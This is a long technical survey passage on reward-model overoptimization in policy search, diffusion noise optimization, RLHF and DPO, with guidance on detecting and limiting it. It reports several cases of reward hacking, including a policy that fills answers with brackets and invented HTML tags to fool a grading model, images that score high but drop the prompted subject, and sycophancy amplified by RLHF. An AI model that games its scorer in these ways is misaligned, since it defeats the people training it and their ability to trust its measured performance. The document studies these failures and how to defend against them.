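The tests used four pretrained models and 64 tasks in five domains. Nineteen tasks involved a point mass, a cheetah, a quadruped or a two-legged walker, and the other 45 involved a humanoid with 69 action dimensions. Searching the code improved on the zero-shot policy by 10–40% in a few tens of episodes. LoLA improved steadily, gaining about 10% in the four simpler domains and 40% on the humanoid within 20 episodes. ReLA's performance fell at first, mainly in the point-mass tasks. Fine-tuning the whole policy network caused larger initial drops, and on the humanoid it destroyed the policy's skill within a few steps. LoLA's advantage depends partly on resetting the simulator to any state it has visited, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

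All these results used the true task reward, so they measure how well the search works when the score is right, not how much it overoptimizes a learned preference score. ReLA's early losses are a related problem, though, because its gradient follows the critic's estimate. When the critic is wrong about unfamiliar states, a step that raises the estimate can lower the true return.

In another experiment in the same paper, Sikchi and colleagues searched for a code from a random start over 3 million training steps on the walker, quadruped and cheetah tasks, using either the true reward or the reconstructed reward φ(s)ᵀz_r. With the reconstructed reward, the search found better policies than the zero-shot ones when it learned from stored data, but performance could drop when it learned from new data that the agent gathered by acting. Searching with the true reward worked better in both settings,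 and best with new data, so the reconstructed reward probably caused the drop. They suspect that the features predict reward poorly in states missing from the pretraining data, and that acting takes the agent into such states. That would be extremal Goodhart in a search over policy codes, although this proxy came from a regression on a known reward, not from human comparisons.

### Fitting a goal to preferences

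It is also possible to search the code without a separate scorer. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, work with frozen policies that play the video game Minecraft. Each policy takes a goal vector g, which normally comes from a prompt. Their method runs the policy about a hundred times with the initial goal g_ref, picks out the best and worst runs, and pairs them. It then adjusts g to minimize the average of

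−log σ(βΔ),

where β is a constant and Δ compares the two runs in a pair. For each run, the method sums log[π(a|s, g) / π(a|s, g_ref)] over all the steps, which measures how much more probable the new goal makes the actions in that run. Δ is the sum for the better run minus the sum for the worse one. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a run's change in log-probability as its score. At the start, g equals g_ref, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 1, raising Δ to 1 lowers the loss to 0.313. The method can then collect new runs with the new goal and repeat, and performance kept improving for up to three rounds.

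On the obsidian-mining task, imitating only the good runs lowered the success rate from 42.0% to 18.2%, while using both good and bad runs raised it to 57.2%.

Across 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 72.0% for the policy GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. A few tasks with very low initial success rates raise these averages considerably. GROOT's success rate on one task rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a relative improvement of 517%. The median improvement was 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1. STEVE-1 never succeeded on two of the tasks, before or after tuning. The method needs successful runs to learn from, and changing the goal can't give the frozen policy a skill it lacks.

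Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the policy's weights with the same loss. In familiar conditions, each approach did better on two of the four tasks compared. When the researchers changed the map, the tools or the positions of objects, goal tuning did 13.4% better than full fine-tuning. They attribute this to overfitting, since full fine-tuning on so few runs can make the policy memorize details of the training maps, while changing only the goal leaves its general skills intact.

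For most tasks, the game's own reward determined which runs were good, so the preference labels were nearly always right. The experiment supports adjusting only the latent code when data are scarce, but it doesn't test what happens when the preferences or a learned scorer are wrong.

### Optimizing the noise in image generators

Image generators provide more direct evidence of overoptimization in latent search. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. With the network and prompt fixed, the noise determines the picture, so it plays the same role as z. The search scores pictures using models trained on human judgments of images.

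Direct noise optimization, or DNO, calculates how the score would change with each number in the noise and adjusts the noise by gradient steps. It includes a penalty meant to keep the noise looking random. Two papers that propose rival methods have examined it. One of them, *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026), used it to raise PickScore, a preference score for images. In four of the paper's examples, the score averaged 22.7 at the start, 25.2 after 10 steps and 26.0 after 30. With more steps, unnatural noise patterns appeared in the textures and the images broke down. Stopping after 10 steps would have kept three quarters of the gain in score.

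Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) report results in *MIRA* for a different score, which rates aesthetics. Their own method, also called MIRA, penalizes changes in the output. They used 45 prompts of the form "generate an image of a fly" and had GPT-4o judge each method's images against unoptimized ones. CLIPScore, a second automatic measure, rates how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Win rate against unoptimized images | CLIPScore |
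|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 56% | 24.1 |
| DNO, 50 steps | 9.04 | 42% | 23.0 |
| MIRA, 50 steps | 5.65 | 60% | 26.0 |

DNO reached by far the highest aesthetic score but had the lowest win rate and CLIPScore. For the fly prompt, it produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. With only 45 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the three win rates is clearly different from 50%. Direct comparisons between MIRA and DNO are more convincing. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images 80% of the time over five repetitions, and so did 100 volunteers.

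GPT-4o's judging may have favoured MIRA somewhat, because its instructions were to avoid overly vibrant colours and extreme sharpening, which are typical of DNO's images. But the volunteers reached the same result without such instructions. The problem depends on the scorer and the generator. With a larger generator and another preference score, HPSv2, volunteers preferred MIRA over DNO only 56% of the time.

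### Why a frozen network doesn't limit the search

The best-of-n results in the same paper show how far DNO had moved. The average scores for the best of 30, 40 and 50 images all fit a normal distribution with a mean of 5.37 and a standard deviation of 0.33. DNO's score of 9.04 is 11 standard deviations above that mean, and about 1 random image in 10²⁸ would reach it if the distribution were exactly normal. The real distribution probably isn't normal that far out, but no realistic number of random draws would produce such an image.

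The earlier bound limits the gain from K nats to σ√(2K), so a rise of 11 standard deviations takes more than 60 nats. Best-of-50 uses 2.9 nats, and choosing among 100 listed policies uses at most 4.6. Every DNO image still comes from the frozen generator, but freezing the weights does not usefully limit how unusual the chosen image can be.

Search without gradients at first optimizes the score less strongly than gradient-based search. Ye and colleagues' method draws a batch of noise samples, keeps those with the highest scores, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. In a test on the image generator SDXL with 200 scored images per prompt, it raised the average aesthetic score from 5.22 to 6.55, compared with 6.35 for best-of-200. Best-of-n levelled off beyond 200 images, while the search was still improving at 1,000.

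A gradient-free search can still overoptimize a score. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, combined small local changes to the noise with fresh random draws. When they searched for bright images, average brightness rose from 0.50 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is pure white, so the images were almost entirely white. Best-of-4 reached 0.58 with a twentieth of the computation. The result shows that such a search can push a score nearly to its maximum, although brightness is not a realistic measure of preference.

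Ye and colleagues also checked whether their search had raised its target score without improving the images. They optimized for one of five scorers at a time and rated the images with the other four. Their images generally scored higher on those four than images from rival methods. This is good evidence that the search wasn't just exploiting errors peculiar to one scorer, but weaker evidence against errors that all five share. A comparison of finished images also can't show whether the other scores had already peaked during the search.

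### Distance in the code and distance in the output

The obvious safeguard is to keep the code close to where it started. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is insufficient, because closeness in the noise does not imply closeness in the images. They prove it for a simple linear process in which each denoising step multiplies the current value by θ and adds random noise of standard deviation σ. After T steps from the starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the two output distributions is

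KL = [θ^(2T)(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^(2T) − 1))] · (z₁ − z₂)².

For θ above 1 and large T, the fraction is close to (θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, the divergence is about 0.001 nats for θ = 1.1, 0.5 for θ = 10 and 50 for θ = 100. Since θ can be arbitrarily large, no single radius is safe for every network.

But a developer searches a single network, where θ is fixed. The divergence then shrinks with the square of the distance, so a small enough radius keeps the outputs close. Limiting the radius can therefore still work, but the proof shows that a developer has to measure the right radius for each network. The proof also covers only a linear process with one number per step, and real generators are far from linear.

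The effect of changing the starting noise depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Ye and colleagues added changes of equal size to SDXL's starting noise at different spatial frequencies. Averaged over 100 prompts, broad, low-frequency changes altered the image most, and the effect fell steadily as the frequency rose. The two papers explain DNO's failures differently. Zhai and colleagues emphasize small changes in the noise that have large effects on the image, while Ye and colleagues emphasize fine texture that people barely notice at first but that strongly affects the scorer. Both explanations can be true, and a single limit on total distance doesn't handle either problem well.

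To limit overoptimization, MIRA penalizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the images before and after optimization. Its images stayed closer to ordinary output than DNO's did, at 0.063 compared with 0.281 on a separate measure of the distance between sets of images. The penalty also removes most of the gain in score, as the table shows. With equal running time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to best-of-50 only 53% of the time on aesthetics, so choosing the best of 50 samples worked about as well for that score as MIRA's penalized gradient search.

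*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) applies a comparable penalty to policies. It runs a gradient search over the codes of behavioral foundation models and subtracts two terms from the estimated return. The first is the squared distance from the starting code. The second is the average of (w − 1)² over the pretraining data, where w is how often the new policy would visit a state and action divided by how often that pair occurs in the data. If a policy spreads its time evenly over half the data and avoids the rest, every w is 2 or 0 and the average is 1. If it spreads its time evenly over only 1% of the data, every w is 100 or 0 and the average is 99.

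These weights cover only states in the data. If the weights were exact, a policy that spent 30% of its time in states absent from the data would have an average weight of 0.7. The method rescales the weights to average 1, which would hide this shortfall. Asadulaev and colleagues tested the method with task rewards, so its effect on a search against learned preferences is unknown.

### What applies to policies

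Some of the image results apply to policies too, because they follow from the structure of the search. A frozen policy network with a continuous code can also contain policies that random codes would almost never produce, and a search can find them. How much behaviour changes with distance in the code also depends on the network. This may be less predictable for policies than for images, because a slightly different action leads to a different state, and the differences can build up over hundreds of steps. LoLA's results on the humanoid are consistent with this, since the code stayed fairly close to its starting point while performance rose by 40%.

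We can only guess how quickly true value would fall in a policy search. DNO optimizes the noise separately for each image, so it can exploit the scorer's errors about that image. The robotics company would choose a single code to use in every situation. As in any choice among whole policies, the search could then exploit mainly the scorer's errors about habits, such as overrating a smooth gait that is about to lead to a fall. A policy search may also have far fewer directions to explore. Sikchi and colleagues used codes of 50 or 100 numbers in the four simpler domains, while a common image generator starts from more than 16,000. Fewer directions probably mean fewer ways to raise the score without raising true value, as a linear model of the search would predict. Both differences suggest that latent search is safer for policies than for images, but it could still select a bad habit that the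 scorer consistently overrates.

The visible signs will differ too, since there is no reason to expect a policy's code to have anything like the fine texture that spoils DNO's images. Ye and colleagues' remedy of searching only low frequencies therefore has no direct equivalent, but a developer could test which directions in the code change behaviour and search only those.

### Running a search

The search should start from a code that already works. Sikchi and colleagues found that starting without the regression code lowered early performance and slowed the search considerably. If the developer has several reasonable prompts or codes, searching from each one helps. Zhao and colleagues tried five starting prompts on a wood-collecting task, and the tuned goal beat the best human-chosen prompt every time. But keeping the highest-scoring of five results adds another round of selection, so the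 developer should use human comparisons to choose among them. The company should also score the robot's actual runs with the full preference model at each step, and use the regression only to find the starting code.

Before starting the search, the company can score about 1,000 random codes and use their mean and standard deviation as a scale for later scores. A long random search might have found a result 3 standard deviations above the mean, but a result 11 above is well outside anything the company has seen.

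To set the radius, the company can measure how far behaviour moves as the code changes. The robot's physics is the same for both codes, so it cancels out of the comparison. The KL divergence between complete runs is the average, over runs of the new policy, of

sum over steps of log[π(a|s, z) / π(a|s, z_start)].

An average of 0.01 nats per step over 300 steps gives 3 nats, about the same as best-of-50. A cautious first limit is 2 nats. Above that, the general bound on the added overestimate, M√(KL/2), exceeds M, the full range of the scorer's errors, so it guarantees nothing. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, any change to that action makes the divergence infinite. In that case, the company can add the same small random noise to both policies' actions or compare which states they visit. It should pay particular attention to states that rarely appear in the clips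 people compared, because the preference model had little training data on them.

A second preference model can score every step of the search with little extra computation. The clearest warning sign of overoptimization is a proxy score that keeps rising while the second score falls. Other signs are a code at the edge of the allowed radius, and behaviour that keeps changing even though the score has almost stopped rising. ReLA and LoLA ended at different codes in the simpler domains but performed about equally well, so a difference between the codes two searches find is not necessarily a bad sign.

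The decision to stop should rest on human judgments. The company could save the code after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps and have people compare each saved policy with the starting one 400 times. With that many comparisons, if the win rate fell 7 percentage points from one saved policy to a later one, that would be a clear reason to stop and go back to the earlier one. If no saved policy wins at least 55% of its comparisons, the company should keep the starting code. Otherwise it should test the chosen policy on fresh comparisons before using it.

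## Fine-tuning the weights against the same score

Suppose the robotics company wants its robot to step over high kerbs, but no latent code makes it lift its feet high enough. The company can train the network's weights to raise the preference model's score. The company with 100 assistants can do the same with assistant 37 instead of deploying it unchanged. In both cases, training may produce a policy that was not in the original family.

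The annotators compared behaviour from the original policies, so the preference model has to extrapolate when the new policy does something else. Training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also tends to lead the policy toward the preference model's errors. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an update that raises the average score also produces responses that the reward model judges less accurately. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimization to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

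### One update

In a policy-gradient update, the policy answers a prompt several times and the preference model scores each answer. The algorithm subtracts the average score b from each score and moves the weights in the direction

average of (score − b) · ∇ log π(y|x).

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. The update multiplies this gradient by the answer's score minus the average score. If four answers score 2, 4, 5 and 9, the average is 5 and the multipliers are −3, −1, 0 and 4. The update makes the first two answers less likely and the last one more likely, while the third adds nothing to the update.

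The policy then produces the next batch of answers with its new weights. After thousands of updates, its answers may look nothing like the ones people compared. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats this shift as a central concern in RLHF.

### The KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π_ref. Training then maximizes

average score − λ · KL(π‖π_ref),

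where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If r(y) is the score of response y, the policy that maximizes this is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

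The formula is an exponential tilt of the starting policy toward high scores. With λ = 0.1, scoring 1 point higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000. A response with zero starting probability stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, but language models give almost every response some probability. Making a one-in-a-billion response certain requires a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the starting policy. Drawing a billion candidates to find that response is impractical, but training can reach it gradually if each update makes similar responses more likely.

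An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Three responses have starting probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the scorer scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, because it rewards a feature that only the third has.

| Penalty λ | Probability of third response | Average score | Average true value | KL in nats |
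|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

Training with a strong penalty mostly moves probability from the second response to the first, which is an improvement, but when the penalty is weak, most of the probability goes to the rare third response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which a few rare responses with extremely high scores can dominate as training gets stronger. A test at mild training strength therefore may not show whether stronger training will increase sycophancy.

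### The reinforcement-learning law

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned policies against the same kind of proxies they had used for best-of-n, and measured true value with the same gold reward model. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d).

The slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

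log d = α/β − 1,

where the gain is β·d. The gain returns to zero at log d = α/β, which is 2.72 times the peak's distance and 7.4 times its KL. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and the gain is gone at 55 nats.

The same α fitted proxies of every size, so small and large proxies differed only in β. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. In this example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats.

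The evidence for this law is weaker than for the best-of-n law, which correctly predicted results that the researchers had not yet collected. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing the full curves. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would make the slope finite, but the resulting formula was much worse at predicting high-KL results from low-KL ones.

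Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The law therefore predicts that a run that peaks after 1,000 steps will lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. Stopping at step 700 would keep 95% of the peak gain, so stopping short of the peak loses little of the gain, as with best-of-n.

The law also suggests that fresh comparisons would help. If a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each one, the total gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). In the example, four stages would raise the gain at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. They did not test it, and it can't hold for very large k, because the gain would then grow without limit.

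### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

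Later experiments show that the penalty can improve results even when training already uses early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and used early stopping in every run. The 3-billion-parameter model started with a win rate of 26.3% against reference answers. Training raised this to 44.2% without the penalty and to 52.8% with it. Tuning may explain some of the difference, because the researchers searched for the best penalty strength and the unpenalized runs had no equivalent setting.

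The penalty made a much larger difference when the scorer was easy to fool. In another experiment, a small language model with access to the correct answers graded solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy answered 37.5% of test problems correctly before training, 1.9% after training without a penalty, and 55.5% after training with one. In a similar run, a smaller policy trained without a penalty produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the grading model scored highly. But when a simple program checked the answers instead, the smaller policy reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and only 44.2% with it. A penalty restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones, so it does more harm when the scorer is reliable.

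Ackermann and colleagues got better results by penalizing the size of the gradient instead of the distance from the starting policy. This favours policies whose score barely changes when the weights change slightly. They reason that true value seldom differs sharply between similar answers, so a narrow peak in the proxy score is probably an error. The method reached 59.2% on the instruction task and 67.8% on the mathematics task with the language-model judge. It may not help with a broad error, such as overrating every long answer, because that need not create a narrow peak.

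They also tested a KL penalty whose reference policy they replaced with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the ideal policy after i rounds with penalty strength λ is the same as with a single penalty of strength λ/i. In practice, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty strength they tried did as well. How a policy is trained can therefore affect its true value even when the theoretical optimum is the same.

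Stopping training at the right time can also work better than adding a penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector to check for signs that the policy was exploiting the reward model, and stopped training when they appeared. With Llama2-7B, this gave higher win rates than a standard KL penalty.

Adding a penalty late may not be enough. *ARMOR* (2026) describes runs resumed from the best policy so far, just as overoptimization was setting in, with penalties of various strengths. The penalties did not stabilize training while still allowing further improvement. The usual KL penalty is high when the policy produces responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but low when the policy merely stops giving good responses. If the reference policy splits its answers evenly between two good responses, dropping one completely gives a KL divergence of only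 0.69 nats.

### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate preference model. Solving the tilt formula for the score gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

so any policy implies a score for each response. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses, so training can raise the implied score of the preferred response relative to the other one. The Minecraft experiments in the previous section used the same kind of loss to adjust a goal vector, whereas DPO adjusts the policy's weights.

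DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate scorer to exploit, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Runs with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

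Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The results confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

DPO can fail in this way because its loss only compares responses that appear in the data. Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for responses A and B, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when A and B remain equally likely. This is true if the policy gives each 50%, but also if it gives each 1% and gives the other 98% to a third response that nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

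Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the penalty during training and reaches better peak performance than standard DPO. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) finds that unreliable comparisons require a very strong penalty, which prevents the large changes a poor starting policy needs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization looks much the same across training methods and model sizes.

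### Why an accurate scorer can train a policy badly

Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each trained policy's implied scores ranked pairs of responses. Among models of the same size, this accuracy was not clearly related to the win rate. Separate reward models show a similar gap, as described in the opening section, and more recent work explains part of it.

A scorer's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while a policy-gradient update also depends on the distances between them. Suppose one scorer gives three equally likely answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The order is the same, so best-of-n would pick the same answer with either scorer, but the second scorer's updates are only a fortieth as large. Multiplying its scores by 40 would fix this. Rescaling doesn't help, though, if a scorer separates answers that the policy rarely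 gives but hardly distinguishes between the policy's usual answers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that raising true value by a given amount takes training time at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. A thousandfold drop in V raises this lower bound tenfold, even for a perfectly accurate scorer.

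In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against each of five learned scorers, the true reward, and a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking correct. The variance was 0.11 for the compressed version, 0.26 for the true reward, and 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned scorers. Although the learned scorers ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answers correctly, less accurate scorers raised true value faster than the compressed version did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned scorer also beat the true reward.

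After one epoch, the gain in true value had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed scorer, and accuracy may help in other sets of scorers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the gain from a learned scorer levels off sooner and can reverse.

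Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for true value to rise as much.

Some scoring errors also do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows why by working out which responses gain probability during training. Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a mediocre one 40% and an excellent one 10%, and the scorer correctly gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The average score is 0.44. In the simplest model of training, each answer gains probability at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The rate is 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 for the mediocre answer and 0.1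 × 0.56 = 0.056 for the excellent one, so the mediocre answer gains faster.

Now suppose the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0. The average drops to 0.2, so the excellent answer gains at a rate of 0.08 and the mediocre one declines at the same rate. The mistake helps because it keeps the policy from settling on the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

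An error is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's current average, because training makes that response less likely anyway. An error on a very rare response is also harmless at first, because the response's low probability keeps its effect small. The guarantee covers only a fixed amount of training, though. As training gets longer, a response must be exponentially rarer for its error to stay harmless, which is why a 2% response could take over in the earlier example.

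Shang and colleagues used these results to build a new accuracy test, which ignores a wrong ranking if every response that should have lost scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured true value with another reward model. The new test usually predicted the gain in true value better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A company choosing a preference model for fine-tuning should therefore try the leading candidates in short training runs and have people judge the results.

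### The case for leaving the family

A fixed family of policies may not include one that behaves the way people want. Rho, Kim and colleagues (*PrefPI*, 2026) trained robot policies to behave in ways the original policies almost never did, using only preferences among the robot's own attempts.

In each round, the robot makes a few dozen attempts and someone selects the best ones. The method trains one version of the policy on the selected attempts and another on all successful attempts so far. It then combines them so that an attempt τ has a probability proportional to

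p(τ) · (p₊(τ)/p(τ))^w,

where p₊ is the version trained on the selected attempts and p is the other. The exponent w sets the strength. Suppose 10% of attempts lift an object unusually high, and all of them are among the 40% selected. They then make up 25% of the selected attempts. With w = 1, the combined policy simply imitates the selection and lifts high 25% of the time. With w = 5, the value used for the larger policies, it does so 96% of the time. The formula only reweights existing behaviour, but the trained network also generalizes, so the next round may include slightly higher lifts for someone to select.

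On a real robot arm, three rounds totaling 150 attempts raised the height at which the arm carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In separate runs, average task time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds and throwing distance rose 4.5-fold. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with other methods in simulation, using the same number of preference labels for each. One alternative, DSRL, trains a reward model and then adjusts only the noise fed into a frozen policy, a form of latent search. It barely changed the robot's behaviour on three tasks that required something new. DPO changed it somewhat, but less than PrefPI did. FDPP, which fine-tunes the policy against a learned reward model, beat PrefPI on one of these tasks but did not improve speed on another. The researchers retrained the reward models for DSRL and FDPP in every round, because a model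 trained only on early attempts might misjudge new behaviour. When the original policy already showed the desired behaviour some of the time, imitating the best attempts worked about as well as PrefPI.

Large changes often made the policy less reliable. In simulation, pushing harder for speed, height or distance lowered the success rate by 20–30%, and to about 30% on one task. The method selected only successful attempts for the larger policies, but they still became worse at the task as they moved into unfamiliar behaviour. The experiments used measurable goals such as height and speed, so they don't show what happens when people's choices are inconsistent or favour a bad habit.

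Starting with a more varied policy helped. Rho and colleagues trained two policies on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for the first policy and from 14 to 16 cm for the second. After preference training, the first policy reached about 24 cm and succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the second reached about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time.

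## Choosing between the three methods

A robotics company whose network takes a latent code could use any of the three methods: score 1,000 random codes and keep the best one, search for a better code by gradient steps, or fine-tune the network's weights. Each method can do harm if the company pushes it too hard, so a single result from each is weak evidence of which method is best. For example, the company might compare best-of-1,000 before it reaches its peak performance with a training run that is already well past its peak.

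A fair comparison starts every method from the same policy, uses the same scorer for all of them, and tests each method at many strengths. It also needs a common measure of strength, but the obvious candidates all have problems.

### KL divergence and proxy score

Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same proxies and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL. It needed more nats both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. They concluded that KL works well for tracking one method but should not be used to compare different ones.

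A policy can move a long way in KL without changing its proxy score or its true value. Suppose an assistant's answers contain ten places where it is equally likely to use British or American spelling. If training makes it always choose American spelling, that adds 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, which is more than the KL of best-of-1,000 sampling. A small KL can also accompany an important change. Raising the probability of a disastrous answer from 0.1% to 5% adds only 0.15 nats.

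Best-of-n wastes little KL because it changes a response's probability only according to its score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which best-of-n often achieved a higher win rate than KL-penalized reinforcement learning at the same KL.

The inefficiency seems to come from the training process, because the ideal result of KL-penalized training is at least as efficient as best-of-n. That ideal is the exponential tilt from the previous section, which has the highest average proxy score of any policy with the same KL. If scores are normally distributed, a tilt of K nats raises the average by √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats and raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations, while a tilt with the same KL would raise it by 3.44.

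Best-of-n is also close to the tilted policy with the same average score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) relates the distance between them to best-of-n's own KL and average score. For normally distributed scores, this relation gives a distance of only 0.66 nats when n is 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the tilt by reweighting the same 8,192 responses per prompt used for best-of-n, so they trained no policy. The peak gold score grew with the number of comparisons in almost the same way for both methods. In all five combinations of proxy size and label noise, the share of variance explained by √(log M) differed between the methods by at most one percentage point. Real training can end up far from the ideal tilt, especially in runs like Gao and colleagues' main ones, which had no KL penalty to discourage irrelevant changes.

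For latent search, KL can be infinite even if the behaviour has changed only moderately. A search that always ends at one code puts all its probability on a single point, so its KL from a normal distribution over codes is infinite. If a method instead shifts the whole distribution of codes, the KL between the codes is an upper limit on the KL between the outputs, because passing both distributions through the same frozen network cannot make them easier to tell apart. Moving every standard normal code by a distance t in one direction gives a KL of t²/2 nats between the codes.

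Proxy score is a better common measure, because all three methods try to raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. But reinforcement learning at first had to raise the proxy score further than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score. In that experiment, best-of-n was the better choice for a small improvement and reinforcement learning for the largest one, provided training stopped near that peak.

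Proxy scores are comparable only when they come from the same scorer, and a high score does not show that a method worked, so Zhai and colleagues judged images mainly by win rate.

### Scorer queries and compute

Scorer queries are easy to count, but they can provide very different amounts of information. Each query in best-of-n returns one number, while a gradient step through the scorer also returns which way to move each component of the code. That is how 50 steps of noise optimization could reach an aesthetic score that random sampling would practically never find.

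More information per query does not always produce a higher score, though. In *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for raising PickScore, an image preference score, on four image generators. Each method used the same number of generator calls, about 3,200. Best-of-n beat ORIGEN, a gradient-based search, on all four generators, even though ORIGEN also needed extra computation for its gradients. Another gradient-based method beat best-of-n on three of the four. The paper's own search, which estimates a direction from small random changes to the noise, had the highest PickScore on every generator, but its lead over best-of-n ranged from 0.01 to 0.88 points.

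Which method scored higher also depended on the task. When the goal was to draw the right number of objects, the new search beat best-of-n by 0.95 to 0.84 on one generator and 0.96 to 0.93 on another. When the goal was to place objects correctly, it lost by 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.68 to 0.90. Kim and colleagues think the search depends too heavily on its starting point in such tasks, where a small shift in position can change the score greatly. Fresh random draws avoid that problem. These are the scores the methods were optimizing, so they measure how well each method searches, not how much it overoptimizes.

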